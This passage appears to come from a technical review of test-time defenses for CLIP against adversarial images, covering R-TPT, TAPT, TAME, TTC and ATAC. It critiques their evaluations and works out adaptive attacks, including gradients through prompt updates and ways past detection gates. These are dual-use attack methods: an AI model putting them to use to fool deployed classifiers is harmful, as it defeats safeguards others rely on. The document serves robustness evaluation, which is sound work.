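Step 3 departs from TPT, an earlier method that tunes prompts to improve accuracy on clean images. TPT lowers the entropy of the average prediction p̄ over the kept views. For B views with predictions p^b, this marginal entropy has two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[H(p^b)+\mathrm{KL}(p^b\,\|\,\bar p)\Big]$$

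The Kullback–Leibler term measures how far each view's prediction is from the average. R-TPT drops this term and keeps only the pointwise entropy H(p^b), because the average may be wrong on an adversarial image, and the term could then pull correct predictions toward it.

Suppose there are two classes and two views, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 1% on the perturbed image and 70% on a cropped view. The average is 35.5%, so lowering the marginal entropy pushes the prediction on the cropped view toward the wrong class. Lowering the pointwise entropy pushes it toward the correct class. It also pushes the prediction on the perturbed image toward the wrong class, but only about a quarter as hard, because a prediction of 99% is nearly saturated.

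This rule helps only if the model still classifies some views correctly. If a perturbation still works after cropping and most views are misclassified, step 3 makes the model more certain of the wrong label, much as the Anti-adversary layer does.

Anyone reproducing the vote should check how the code computes its weights. The published formula is a plain softmax of the reliability scores, so a view that scores 0.2 below another still gets 82% as much weight. But Sheng and colleagues show an adversarial image whose weight is close to zero, which suggests that their code scales the scores first. Dividing the scores by 0.01, for example, would reduce the 82% to almost zero.

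### How TAPT labels an image

*TAPT* tunes vectors inside the image encoder. It tests three designs: vectors in the image encoder only, vectors shared between both encoders, and separate vectors for each encoder. All three use nine layers.

Before deployment, the defender tunes the prompts on adversarial ImageNet images to get a starting point p₀, then records the mean and variance of the image encoder's embeddings at every layer, once with adversarially tuned prompts and once with ordinary tuned prompts.

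At test time TAPT makes 63 random crops and flips, adds the image itself and keeps the most certain 10%, or about six views. It then takes one step to lower

$$L_{\text{TAPT}}=L_{\text{entropy}}+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

L_entropy is the marginal entropy, including the term that R-TPT drops. L_adv measures how far the kept views are from the adversarial statistics recorded in advance:

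$$L_{\text{adv}}=\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^{M}\Big(\|\mu_l-\mu_{\text{adv},l}\|_1+\|\sigma_l^2-\sigma_{\text{adv},l}^2\|_1\Big)$$

M is the number of layers, and μ_l and σ²_l are the mean and variance over the kept views at layer l. L_clean has the same form but uses the clean statistics. TAPT labels the image with the updated prompts and resets them before the next image.

R-TPT's update moves only the class vectors, so the image embedding stays where the attacker put it. TAPT's update can move the image embedding itself, which makes the tuning better able to correct an error but also gives an attacker more reason to steer it.

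### The gradient through one update

Let L(p; x) be the loss that the defense minimizes and ℓ(x, p) the attacker's loss for the correct label. If the defense takes one plain gradient step, the deployed prompt is

$$p_1=p_0-\eta\,\nabla_p L(p_0;x)$$

Because p₁ depends on x, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\ell}{dx}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}(x,p_1)-\eta\,\nabla_x\Big[\nabla_pL(p_0;x)\cdot v\Big],\qquad v=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p}(x,p_1)$$

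with v held constant inside the bracket. The direct term ∂ℓ/∂x treats p₁ as fixed. In the other term, v is the direction in which the attacker would like the prompt to move, and the derivative of the bracket identifies the pixels that make the defense move it that way.

For R-TPT the full matrix of second derivatives would have about 308 million entries, one for each pair of a pixel value and a prompt number. The software never has to build it, because it needs only the product with v. If some part of the model doesn't support second derivatives, the attacker can estimate the product from two ordinary gradients with a small number h:

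$$\nabla_x\Big[\nabla_pL(p_0;x)\cdot v\Big]\approx\frac{\nabla_xL(p_0+hv;x)-\nabla_xL(p_0-hv;x)}{2h}$$

#### A worked example

Let the image be a single number x and the prompt a single number p. The model is correct when the margin 1 + x − 3p is positive. The defense minimizes L = (p − x)²/2, starting from p₀ = 0 with η = 0.5. The gradient ∇_p L = p − x equals −x at the start, so the step gives p₁ = 0.5x. The true margin is therefore

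$$1+x-3(0.5x)=1-0.5x$$

The clean image has x = 1, and a budget of 1.5 lets the attacker choose any x from −0.5 to 2.5. An attacker who reruns the tuning at every step but treats p₁ as a constant gets a gradient of 1 for the margin and so lowers x. The full gradient is 1 + (−3)(0.5) = −0.5, so an attacker who uses it raises x. With steps of 0.5, the two attacks go as follows:

| Attack step | x, prompt held fixed | True margin | x, full gradient | True margin |
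|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | −0.25 |

An attack that holds the prompt fixed produces an image that is harder to misclassify than the clean one, so an evaluator would count that image as robust. An attack that uses the full gradient, which includes the prompt's dependence on the image, causes a misclassification within the same budget.

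The fixed-prompt attack fails here because the effect of x through the prompt is larger than its direct effect and has the opposite sign. With η = 0.1, the true margin would be 1 + 0.7x, and both attackers would lower x. On a real image, the two effects may have opposite signs at some pixels and the same sign at others. A tester can count the pixels whose gradient changes sign when the prompt term is included. If there are few, holding p₁ fixed weakens PGD only slightly.

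#### Why the optimizer matters

R-TPT uses the Adam optimizer and TAPT uses its variant AdamW. Both divide the gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step after a reset, that estimate comes from the current gradient g alone. Apart from weight decay, the update is then

$$p_1=p_0-\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+10^{-8}}\approx p_0-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g),\qquad g=\nabla_pL(p_0;x)$$

If the code resets the optimizer along with the prompt, R-TPT changes nearly every prompt parameter by about 0.005 and TAPT by about 0.0005. The image determines only whether each parameter increases or decreases.

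The sign function is flat except at zero, so this step shatters the gradient. If an entry of g is 0.0001 and grows by 1%, a plain gradient step also grows by 1%, but the Adam step grows by only about 0.0001%. An attacker who differentiates exactly through the update therefore gets almost no gradient from the prompt term, and the result is close to holding p₁ fixed. An attack that simply calls the defense's code can also omit the prompt term by accident, without any warning, because PyTorch's optimizers don't record their steps for differentiation by default.

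BPDA can get around the flat Adam step by running Adam in the forward pass and using the suitably scaled derivative of a plain gradient step in the backward pass. But this substitute isn't always better than holding the prompt fixed. In the worked example, an Adam step sets p₁ to 0.5 for every positive x, so the margin is x − 0.5. An attacker who holds the prompt fixed now correctly lowers x, and at x = 0.25 the margin is −0.25. The substitute raises x to 2.5, where the margin is 2. If the fixed-prompt attacker lowers x below zero, however, p₁ jumps to −0.5 and the margin returns to 2 or more.

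R-TPT's prompt has 2,048 numbers, and many of their signs may change during an attack. The combined effect of these changes could be smoother than in the example, which would favor the substitute. A tester should run both attacks and keep the highest-loss image found at any step of each search.

### What each gradient costs

The options differ in what they leave out:

| Gradient | Derivatives needed | What it omits |
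|---|---|---|
| Keep p₀ and use only the original image | first | the views and the tuning |
| Rerun the tuning at each step and hold p₁ fixed | first | the pixels' effect on the prompt |
| Differentiate through the update (full unrolling) | second | nothing in principle, but Adam's flat step needs a substitute |

Averaging over random views works with either of the last two. Using n independent draws takes n times as long, but needs no extra memory if the attacker processes them one at a time.

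Full unrolling takes less memory for R-TPT than its 64 views suggest. Its prompt enters only the text encoder, and the pixels affect the tuning only through the image embeddings. The second derivatives therefore stay out of the image encoder, and an attacker can save memory as follows:

1. Encode all 64 views and store only their embeddings.
2. Run the tuning and the vote on those embeddings, then compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to each embedding.
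3. Encode the same views again in small batches and carry each gradient back to the pixels.

The gradient is the same as if the attacker had kept everything in memory, but the attacker has to encode each view twice. Memory use then depends mainly on the batch size and the text encoder. For a ViT-B/16 image encoder in half precision, a rough estimate is 0.1 GB of intermediate values per view, or about 6 GB if the attacker keeps all 64 views at once.

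TAPT requires second derivatives through the image encoder, so the software must also keep values from the defense's backward pass. This may double or triple the memory per view. But only about six views enter the loss, so one update should still fit on an ordinary research graphics card.

Time is the larger obstacle. R-TPT's 0.58 seconds per image falls to 0.20 with 16 views. TAPT with separate vectors for the two encoders adds 0.165 seconds per image. A 100-step attack on one image therefore takes at least this long:

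| Random draws per step | R-TPT, 64 views | R-TPT, 16 views | TAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 seconds | 20 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 20 | 19 minutes | 7 minutes | 6 minutes |

These figures include only the defense's computation, and the attacker's backward passes would multiply them by a small factor. The timings in each column also come from different graphics cards than those in the others, so they don't show which defense is faster.

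A tester can develop the attack on R-TPT with 16 views and confirm it with 64. The number of views made little difference on UCF101, where accuracy under Sheng and colleagues' attack was 41.0% with 64 views and 40.0% with 16. R-TPT may also need fewer than twenty draws, because each run already averages many views.

### R-TPT: most of the gain comes from the vote

Sheng and colleagues switched parts of R-TPT on and off to measure what each contributes. The results below are for a ResNet50 image encoder at 1/255. The fine-grained average covers eight datasets, and the ImageNet average covers ImageNet and four variants.

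| Parts in use | Fine-grained, clean | Fine-grained, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 53.2% | 2.4% | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| Entropy tuning | 55.2% | 3.6% | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| Plain vote | 50.6% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 29.5% |
| Plain vote and entropy tuning | 53.3% | 44.3% | 46.7% | 34.2% |
| Weighted vote | 51.6% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 33.4% |
| Weighted vote and entropy tuning | 53.7% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 35.4% |

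Simply averaging predictions over random views accounts for 38.9 of the 43.4 points that R-TPT gains on the fine-grained datasets. Adding prompt tuning to the weighted vote raises accuracy by 1.5 points under attack and by 2.1 points on clean images. The tuning may therefore slightly improve the classifier in general, with little effect specific to adversarial images.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing from marginal to pointwise entropy. All four scores in the row for entropy tuning alone match those Sheng and colleagues report for TPT, which uses marginal entropy. Either that row is TPT, or the two objectives give the same averages. No row compares the two objectives when the vote is switched on, where the pointwise version should help most.

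#### The Aircraft results

The averages include the Aircraft column, where the clean and attacked scores are identical. In the conference supplement by Sheng and colleagues, undefended CLIP's clean and attacked Aircraft scores also match with two more encoders, at 30.0% with ViT-L/14 and 18.1% with ViT-B/32. Even methods that draw random views have matching scores to the decimal every time, which would rarely happen in two separate runs on 3,333 images. The runs may have used the same images and random seeds, or the tables may contain one set of numbers twice.

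A note on the August 2025 revision records that Sheng and colleagues corrected the Aircraft results. Leaving out the faulty column gives these averages over the other seven datasets:

| Image encoder and budget | Plain CLIP | TPT | Plain vote | R-TPT | R-TPT average with Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 1/255 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 44.8% | 49.9% | 45.8% |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 43.7% | 41.2% |
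| ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 51.4% |

The fault made R-TPT's gain under this attack look smaller than it was, but it didn't change the ranking. Weighting and tuning together add 5.1 to 8.5 points to the plain vote.

#### Signs that the attack does not fit the defense

Sheng and colleagues made all their adversarial images on CLIP before adaptation, and their own results contain two signs of how much this matters.

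They also tested FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. On Flowers, plain CLIP's accuracy is 4.8% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, so FGSM is the weaker attack on the model that both target. But R-TPT's accuracy is lower under FGSM (49.2%) than under PGD (51.9%). The same happens on the texture dataset DTD (32.5% and 33.5%). PGD's extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to one uncropped image and one prompt, and that fit doesn't carry over to the random views.

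The other sign is that a hardened TeCoA model averages 13.1% accuracy at 4/255 in the main paper but 32.2% in the supplement, though its clean accuracy is 33.4% in both. The supplement's attack most likely used ordinary CLIP, since it lowers the hardened model's accuracy by only 1.2 points. The supplement compares R-TPT (36.6%) with APT on a hardened encoder (38.9%) under this attack, so the comparison can't show which would do better against an informed attacker.

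#### What to attack in R-TPT

The ablation suggests attacking the vote first. The attacker looks for one perturbation that makes the weighted average wrong over many random views:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sum_i w_i\,p_y\big(A_i(x+\delta);\,p\big)\Big]$$

Here A_i is a random augmentation, w_i is the view's weight and p_y is the probability of the correct class. The simplest version fixes p at "a photo of a" and needs no second derivatives. If this version already brings accuracy close to zero, the prompt term hardly matters. If it doesn't, the tester can rerun the tuning at each step and then add the gradient through the update.

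A perturbation fitted to the original image alone makes that image an outlier among its views, so it gets almost no weight in the vote. An attack that accounts for this weighting has to move most views toward the same wrong class. Those views then remain close to each other, keep their high reliability scores and outvote the rest.

The attacker can differentiate through crops and flips, but AugMix's standard operations include reducing the number of color levels, which has no ordinary derivative. In the backward pass, the attacker can treat such an operation as the identity. The attacker can also keep the selection of low-entropy views fixed within each attack step, but must recompute it at the next.

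Random resizing and padding failed against attacks that averaged gradients over its random transformations, which is a reason to expect a large drop in R-TPT's robust accuracy too. R-TPT could do better because a perturbation has to fool most of 64 views, but no published result shows how much better.

### TAPT under AutoAttack

*TAPT* reports AutoAttack results at 1/255. The baselines are adversarially tuned prompts that stay fixed after training on ImageNet. Adding the reported gains to the baselines gives these averages over ImageNet and ten other datasets:

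| Where the learned vectors go | ViT-B/16, fixed → TAPT | ViT-B/32, fixed → TAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder only | 16.3 → 48.9% | 10.5 → 44.6% |
| Both encoders, shared | 15.6 → 41.5% | 11.1 → 42.5% |
| Both encoders, separate | 17.2 → 53.8% | 11.0 → 49.0% |

AutoAttack's results look odd beside those of other attacks. With separate vectors and ViT-B/16, it is the strongest of the three attacks on fixed prompts, which keep 17.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, 22.7% under PGD and 27.5% under DI. DI randomly resizes and pads the image at each step to help the perturbation transfer. Yet TAPT keeps more accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD on Caltech101 (80.3% vs. 79.0%), and its average accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under DI (53.8% vs. 50.1%).

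An attack that fully accounted for TAPT would be unlikely to lose its advantage in this way. More probably, AutoAttack ran on the model with its starting prompts, and TAPT then received the finished images. This fits the threat model, in which the attacker perturbs images "prior to inference". Running AutoAttack through TAPT would also have been very slow. At 0.165 seconds per adaptation, the 5,000 queries of its Square attack would take almost 14 minutes per image. If half of ImageNet's 50,000 test images survived to that stage, Square alone would take about eight months on one graphics card.

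Unlike R-TPT, TAPT gets much of its measured gain from the tuning. The *TAPT* supplement gives this breakdown on ImageNet:

| What the test-time step minimizes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed prompts) | 21.16% |
| Alignment loss only | 28.74% |
| Entropy loss only | 38.25% |
| Both | 48.18% |

Entropy tuning alone adds 17.1 points for TAPT, compared with 1.2 points for R-TPT's text prompt. The two experiments use different models and attacks, but the larger gain is consistent with TAPT's ability to move the image embedding.

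TAPT's gain calls for caution because its update is so small. If the optimizer starts fresh for each image, the step changes each value in the prompt by only about 0.0005, yet accuracy more than doubles. The update could correct many predictions because the perturbations were fitted very closely to the starting prompts. An attacker could test this without differentiating through the update, by looking for a perturbation that fools the model on many prompts within 0.0005 of p₀. If it still fools the model after TAPT's step, the measured gain came largely from fragile perturbations.

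### TAPT's own adaptive tests

The supplement reports two adaptive attacks. Neither description includes differentiating through the prompt update.

In the defense-aware attack, the attacker knows that TAPT adapts the prompt to the image and responds with input diversity, as in DI. Average accuracy under this attack is 50.1%. It seems to be the main paper's DI test under another name, since the two have the same results for Caltech101 (80.5%) and Flowers (51.1%). Random resizing may help a perturbation survive TAPT's crops, but the attack does not use TAPT's losses or its updated prompts.

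The white-box attack optimizes the image jointly against CLIP's similarity loss and TAPT's alignment loss. Average accuracy under this attack is 46.3%. The supplement doesn't specify the number of steps, the relative weight of the two losses, or whether the attacker tries to raise or lower the alignment loss.

The nearest comparison with a plain attack comes from an experiment on how often TAPT resets its prompts. When it resets them after every image, accuracy under attack is 49.92% on ImageNet and averages 47.85% on the other ten datasets. The main paper doesn't name the attack, but it was probably 100-step PGD.

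| Attack | ImageNet | Average of the other ten | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack, probably PGD | 49.9% | 47.9% | 48.0% |
| Defense-aware (DI) | 53.8% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| White-box, with alignment loss | 48.9% | 46.0% | 46.3% |

The defense-aware attack is 2.1 points weaker than the plain one, so it adds no evidence of robustness. The supplement argues that TAPT creates a dilemma because accounting for the defense makes an attack less effective. The white-box attack is some evidence against this because it is 1.7 points stronger than the plain one, though the effect is small and the attack converged slowly.

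This attack is too weak for the 1.7-point drop to establish that TAPT is robust, although it may be. The attack targets the alignment loss but omits the entropy loss, which contributed more in the breakdown above. It also adds the defense's loss to the attacker's objective instead of accounting for how that loss changes the prompt.

In the worked example with a plain gradient step, suppose the attacker holds the prompt fixed and tries to lower both the margin and the defense's loss at p₀, which is x²/2. Lowering either one moves x down from 1, and the true margin rises. If the attacker tries to raise the defense's loss instead, the result depends on the weight given to that loss. A weight of 2 moves x to 2.5 and causes an error, while a weight of 0.5 still moves x the wrong way. Using the full gradient moves x in the right direction without a weight to tune.

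In the reset experiment, when TAPT never resets its prompts, accuracy under attack falls to 0.48% on ImageNet and 3.79% on the other datasets. The main paper recommends resetting after every image to avoid poisoning, in which one image corrupts the prompt used for later ones. Repeated entropy minimization could cause such a collapse even if no attacker tries to steer the tuning. Resetting limits the damage to one update, but a full-gradient attack would still try to control that update.

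### TAME and independent tests

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who also designed TAPT, extend it in *TAME* by replacing its single set of prompts with a bank of expert prompts. A small routing network mixes the experts for each image, and the defense then tunes the mixture. *TAME* keeps TAPT's entropy and alignment losses and adds one that encourages varied experts and balanced use of them.

Under AutoAttack, TAME reaches 54.1% with ViT-B/16 and 49.1% with ViT-B/32, only 0.3 and 0.1 points above TAPT's best results. This comparison assumes that the two evaluations used the same settings. The attacker again has full knowledge of the target model and perturbs images before inference.

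In TAME, an attacker can also influence the prompt through routing. A perturbation can change which experts the network selects before tuning starts, so an attack that holds the mixture fixed misses this effect as well as the effect on the update. A full attack needs derivatives through both the routing and the update. If the routing network makes a hard selection of a few experts, a small change to some images will abruptly change the selection, and the attacker will need a smooth substitute for that step too.

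As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published an attack that differentiates through the prompt updates of TAPT, R-TPT or TAME. Comparisons in papers on competing defenses are no substitute for such an attack if they reuse adversarial images made on a fixed model.

Even a test on 200 images would be informative. With 20 draws per step, the attack takes at least 18 hours for TAPT and 22 hours for R-TPT with 16 views, so a few days on one graphics card should be enough once the backward passes are included. At accuracies near 50%, the standard error for 200 images is about 3.5 points. The test therefore couldn't confirm a 1.7-point difference, but it could detect a collapse like those of the earlier test-time defenses.

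## Attacking defenses that first judge whether an image was attacked

R-TPT and TAPT adapt to every image, clean or not. A correction can spoil a clean image, so other defenses first compute a score that their designers expect to separate clean images from attacked ones. They step in only if the score crosses a threshold. The score and threshold form a gate. If F(x) is plain CLIP's label, C(x) the label after correction, s(x) the score and s* the threshold, the defense returns

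$$D(x)=\begin{cases}C(x)&\text{if } s(x)>s^\star\\F(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

TTC and ATAC are gated defenses with published adaptive results, and neither tunes prompts. TTC (Xing and colleagues) changes the image. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), which presents a later counterattack method, describes TTC as using CLIP's image encoder "without any tuning". ATAC (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects the image's embedding instead.

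Both matter for prompt tuning because researchers compare them with R-TPT on the same datasets under the same attacks. Malik and colleagues also put their gate before prompt tuning with R-TPT, raising the average of clean and attacked accuracy from 68.8% to 73.2% when the attacks targeted only CLIP. *TTP* (CVPR 2026) also detects attacked images before adapting.

### Two ways past a gate

An attack on a gated defense succeeds if it finds either of these within the budget:

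- an image that CLIP mislabels and the gate lets through
- an image that the gate flags and that has a wrong label after the correction

Designers often justify a gate by showing how well its score separates clean images from attacked ones. Su and Balogh, for example, report nearly perfect separation for ATAC. But that result is for ordinary attacks, which aren't designed to control the score. An adaptive attacker starts from a clean image, which the gate usually lets through, and only has to change CLIP's prediction while keeping the score on the clean side of the threshold.

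A gate can make a prompt defense easier to attack. When Malik and colleagues' gate is placed in front of R-TPT, an image that passes as clean skips prompt tuning. The attacker then needs gradients through plain CLIP and the gate, but not through R-TPT's 64 views or prompt update.

The second route doesn't require fooling CLIP if the correction damages clean images. TTC's stronger setting cuts clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.7% to 34.0%, so triggering the correction may be enough to cause misclassification for many images.

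### TTC: counterattacking images that look too stable

Xing and colleagues observed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. They call this false stability, and TTC measures it with the ratio

$$r(x)=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

where f is the image encoder and n is random noise. TTC then works as follows:

1. It adds noise of up to 4/255 to each pixel value and computes r.
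2. If r is at least 0.2, it stops and classifies the noisy image.
3. If r is lower, it runs a counterattack, using PGD to move the embedding as far as possible from its starting point. The counterattack may change each pixel value by up to 4/255.
4. It averages the perturbations from all steps, giving later ones more weight, and classifies the result. With two steps, the starting noise gets 1.6% of the weight, the first step 11.7% and the second 86.7%.

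The counterattack uses no labels. Its objective moves the embedding away from where the attacker put it, but does not direct it toward the correct class.

#### Why attacked images might be stable

Xing and colleagues explain false stability with a linear approximation. Small noise n moves the embedding by about Jn, where J is the matrix of the embedding's derivatives with respect to the pixels. PGD moves the image along directions that change the embedding strongly, and random noise has almost no component in those directions.

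This explanation is incomplete. If the noise is independent across pixels and uniform between −a and a, the average squared movement is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jn\|^2=\frac{a^2}{3}\,\|J\|_F^2$$

where ‖J‖²_F is the sum of all the squared derivatives. An attacked image is more stable on average only if this sum is smaller there than at the clean image, and the direction of the attack doesn't settle that. The evidence for false stability is therefore empirical and comes from averages over 100 images per dataset.

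Malik and colleagues found that the effect is slight and reverses under stronger noise, so their gate flags images that move too much, whereas TTC's flags those that move too little. They also found that the difference largely disappears in adversarially trained CLIP models. For similar reasons, Xing and colleagues still compute r with the original encoder when they add TTC to a hardened model.

#### TTC's reported results

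Xing and colleagues attack plain CLIP with 10 steps of PGD, assuming that the attacker knows the model but not the test-time defense. These are averages over 16 datasets:

| Attack budget | Counterattack steps | Clean: CLIP → TTC | Attacked: CLIP → TTC | Attacked, with noise of 4/255 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2 | 61.5 → 59.8% | 2.7 → 39.2% | 3.9% |
| 4/255 | 5 | 61.5 → 56.0% | 0.1 → 20.6% | 0.1% |

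The defense in the second row uses information about the attack that a deployed system wouldn't have. Xing and colleagues used more counterattack steps because they knew the attack was stronger, but they recommend no more than three when the attack is unknown.

Raising the threshold lowers accuracy on clean images and raises it on attacked ones. At 1/255, a threshold of 0.1 gives 61.5% on clean images and 18.1% on attacked ones, while a threshold of 0.4 gives 47.8% and 44.5%. Xing and colleagues chose 0.2 using only clean images, so the choice doesn't depend on any one attack. An attacker with the same public encoder can measure r just as easily.

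#### TTC's own adaptive attack

The Xing and colleagues supplement describes an attack through the counterattack. It replaces the counterattack with a single gradient step and maximizes

$$L\Big(f\big(x'+\delta_0+\eta\,\nabla_{\delta}\|f(x'+\delta_0)-f(x')\|\big),\,y\Big)$$

Here x′ is the attacker's image, δ₀ is random noise, η is the step size and the gradient is evaluated at δ₀. The objective leaves out the gate. The supplement acknowledges that this attack may break TTC but reports no measured result. Su and Balogh later measured the attack's effect on TTC and ran a similar test on their own defense.

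### ATAC: correcting the embedding

ATAC makes five altered copies of the image: one horizontal flip and four rotations, by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. It encodes the image x and its views x₁ to x₅, then computes how far each view's embedding is from the original's:

$$d_i=f(x_i)-f(x),\qquad \bar d=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}d_i$$

The gate's score is the average agreement between these drifts and their mean:

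$$s(x)=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(d_i,\bar d)$$

If s exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces the embedding with

$$f^\star=f(x)+7\,\bar d$$

and classifies that. Otherwise it keeps the original embedding.

(Su and Balogh print each drift with the subtraction reversed, both in the text and in their pseudocode. Taken literally, this would push the embedding away from the views, so their code presumably uses the order above. The score is the same either way, but anyone attacking ATAC should check the sign.)

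The idea is that rotating or flipping an attacked image partly undoes the attack, so all five embeddings drift in a similar direction, while those of a clean image should drift in different directions. Five drifts of equal length would score about 0.45 if they were at right angles to each other, and would need an average pairwise cosine of about 0.65 to reach 0.85.

Su and Balogh tested ATAC on 13 datasets with a ViT-B/32 encoder and 10 steps of PGD at 4/255:

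| Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.57% | 0.11% | 3.6 seconds |
| TTC | 58.65% | 19.74% | 20.7 seconds |
| R-TPT | 60.37% | 33.05% | 916.3 seconds |
| ATAC | 60.20% | 80.94% | 18.4 seconds |

ATAC's accuracy is almost 21 points higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The higher figure can't be robust accuracy, which is accuracy under the worst attack within the budget, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. ATAC's robust accuracy on these datasets is therefore at most its clean accuracy of 60.20%.

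The gap is largest on Country211, where the task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in. ATAC labels 16.45% of the clean photographs correctly and 65.55% of the attacked ones. At least 49% of the photographs therefore get a wrong label when clean and the correct label after an attack.

### How an attack can reveal the correct label

Su and Balogh investigated this themselves and concluded that the attack leaks information about the correct label. Untargeted PGD uses that label to choose the direction in which it pushes the embedding. A defense that can estimate this direction and push the opposite way moves the embedding toward the correct class, even for an image that CLIP would have mislabeled without an attack.

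The large correction step is what allows ATAC to overshoot. A step of 1 would put the embedding at the average of the five views. A step of 7 carries it well past that average. In an invented example, let a single number measure how far the correct class is ahead, with positive values meaning a correct label:

| Image | Clean | Attacked | Average of the views | After a step of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
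| CLIP is right when clean | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| CLIP is wrong when clean | −0.1 | −1.3 | −1.1 | 0.1 |

The views undo only a small part of the attack and would still get the wrong label. Multiplying that shift by seven gives both images the correct label, including the one that CLIP originally misclassified.

TTC's results may show a small amount of the same effect. PCAM has only two labels, so moving an image away from the wrong class leads to the right one. With the threshold at 0.4, TTC scores 57.4% on attacked PCAM images, while plain CLIP scores 52.0% on clean ones.

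#### Accuracy rises with the budget

If the leak explains ATAC's results, a stronger push away from the correct label should make the correction easier. Su and Balogh tested this with a budget of 127.5/255, where ATAC's accuracy averaged 88.74% on six datasets. Together with their results at smaller budgets, this gives a curve that runs the wrong way:

| Dataset | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 127.5/255 |
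|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 52.65% | 64.24% | 86.27% | 95.05% |
| STL-10 | 93.94% | 90.41% | 98.30% | 98.72% |
| Flowers | 64.29% | 54.74% | 85.69% | 92.15% |
| Aircraft | 19.65% | 23.37% | 50.02% | 68.08% |
| DTD | 38.46% | 47.93% | 76.06% | 80.16% |

(The sixth dataset, CIFAR-10, is missing because its figures at 1/255 conflict. The printed accuracy is 81.03%, but the gain printed beside it implies 67.10%.)

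By the grey image argument, ATAC's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 127.5/255 is at most 1%, not 95.05%. Su and Balogh present the test that produced the 95.05% figure as a check on their explanation. It serves that purpose well, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it for a robustness result.

The search at this budget may also have been narrow. If it kept the default ten steps of 1/255, it could move each pixel by at most 10/255 from its random starting value.

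#### Attacks that leak less

Su and Balogh then weakened the link between the attack and the correct label in three ways, using 4,000 images per dataset. All these attacks target plain CLIP and know nothing about ATAC:

| Attack | How it works | CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, 4/255 | pushes away from the correct label for all ten steps | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| Early-stopped PGD | stops as soon as CLIP gives a wrong label | 0.03% | 54.13% |
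| Unsupervised PGD | moves the embedding as far as possible and ignores the labels | 10.04% | 37.51% |
| Targeted PGD | pulls the image toward one wrong label | 0.21% | 35.44% |

Targeted PGD is about as effective as the ordinary attack against plain CLIP, but it reduces ATAC's accuracy by 46 points more than the ordinary attack does. More than half of ATAC's measured accuracy on these datasets therefore depended on which loss the evaluator chose.

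The early-stopped attack is the simplest of the three. It runs PGD but stops just past the decision boundary, which shifts the embedding less and makes the drifts less consistent. Su and Balogh state that accuracy on attacked images no longer exceeds clean accuracy in these tests, but ATAC on DTD is the one exception, scoring 49.73% under early-stopped PGD and 38.46% on clean images.

They also argue that ATAC still outperforms its competitors without the leak. This comparison is uneven because ATAC was scored under targeted PGD and its competitors under ordinary PGD. R-TPT averages 32.6% on the same six datasets, close to ATAC's 35.44%, and does better than ATAC on CIFAR-100, Flowers and DTD. Nobody has reported R-TPT's accuracy under this targeted attack, so it is unclear which defense is more robust.

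#### The AutoAttack result has the same fault

Su and Balogh also test ATAC on the six datasets with an extended, six-attack version of AutoAttack. ATAC averages 59.31% at 1/255 and 60.23% at 4/255, and they conclude that its robustness isn't specific to one attack.

On CIFAR-10, ATAC scores 85.18% under AutoAttack at 4/255 but only 81.04% on clean images. AutoAttack can't have run on ATAC itself, because it counts images the model mislabels before any attack as broken, so a model's accuracy under AutoAttack can't exceed its clean accuracy. The attacked images most probably came from an attack on plain CLIP.

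In that case, AutoAttack's targeted attacks ran on very few images, because its standard code tries each attack only on images that survived the earlier ones, and the first untargeted attack fools plain CLIP on almost every image. The code also returns the clean version of any image that CLIP already mislabels. The leak can't help on those images, which would explain why ATAC's score is so much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

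Plain CLIP correctly labels 60.76% of the clean images in this test. ATAC's accuracy under AutoAttack is 60.23%, which suggests that it restored the correct label for nearly every image that CLIP had originally labeled correctly. That is a good result against transferred untargeted attacks, but it adds little to the PGD result.

### Triggering the correction or avoiding it

Su and Balogh also designed two attacks with full knowledge of ATAC, including its views, threshold and step size. The gate's hard threshold gives no useful gradient, so both attacks replace it with a smooth one while they search:

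$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-40\,(s-0.85)}},\qquad f^\star=f(x)+7\,g\,\bar d$$

The correction is almost complete at a score of 0.95, where g is 0.98, and almost disappears at 0.75, where g is 0.02. Further from the threshold, g is nearly flat, so each attack also includes the score itself in its objective.

The first strategy, called Lure, tries to trigger the correction and make it fail:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L(f^\star,y)+\lambda s$$

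L(f*, y) is the classification loss computed from the corrected embedding. The attack searches for a perturbation that still works after the flip and the rotations, so that the corrected embedding also gets a wrong label.

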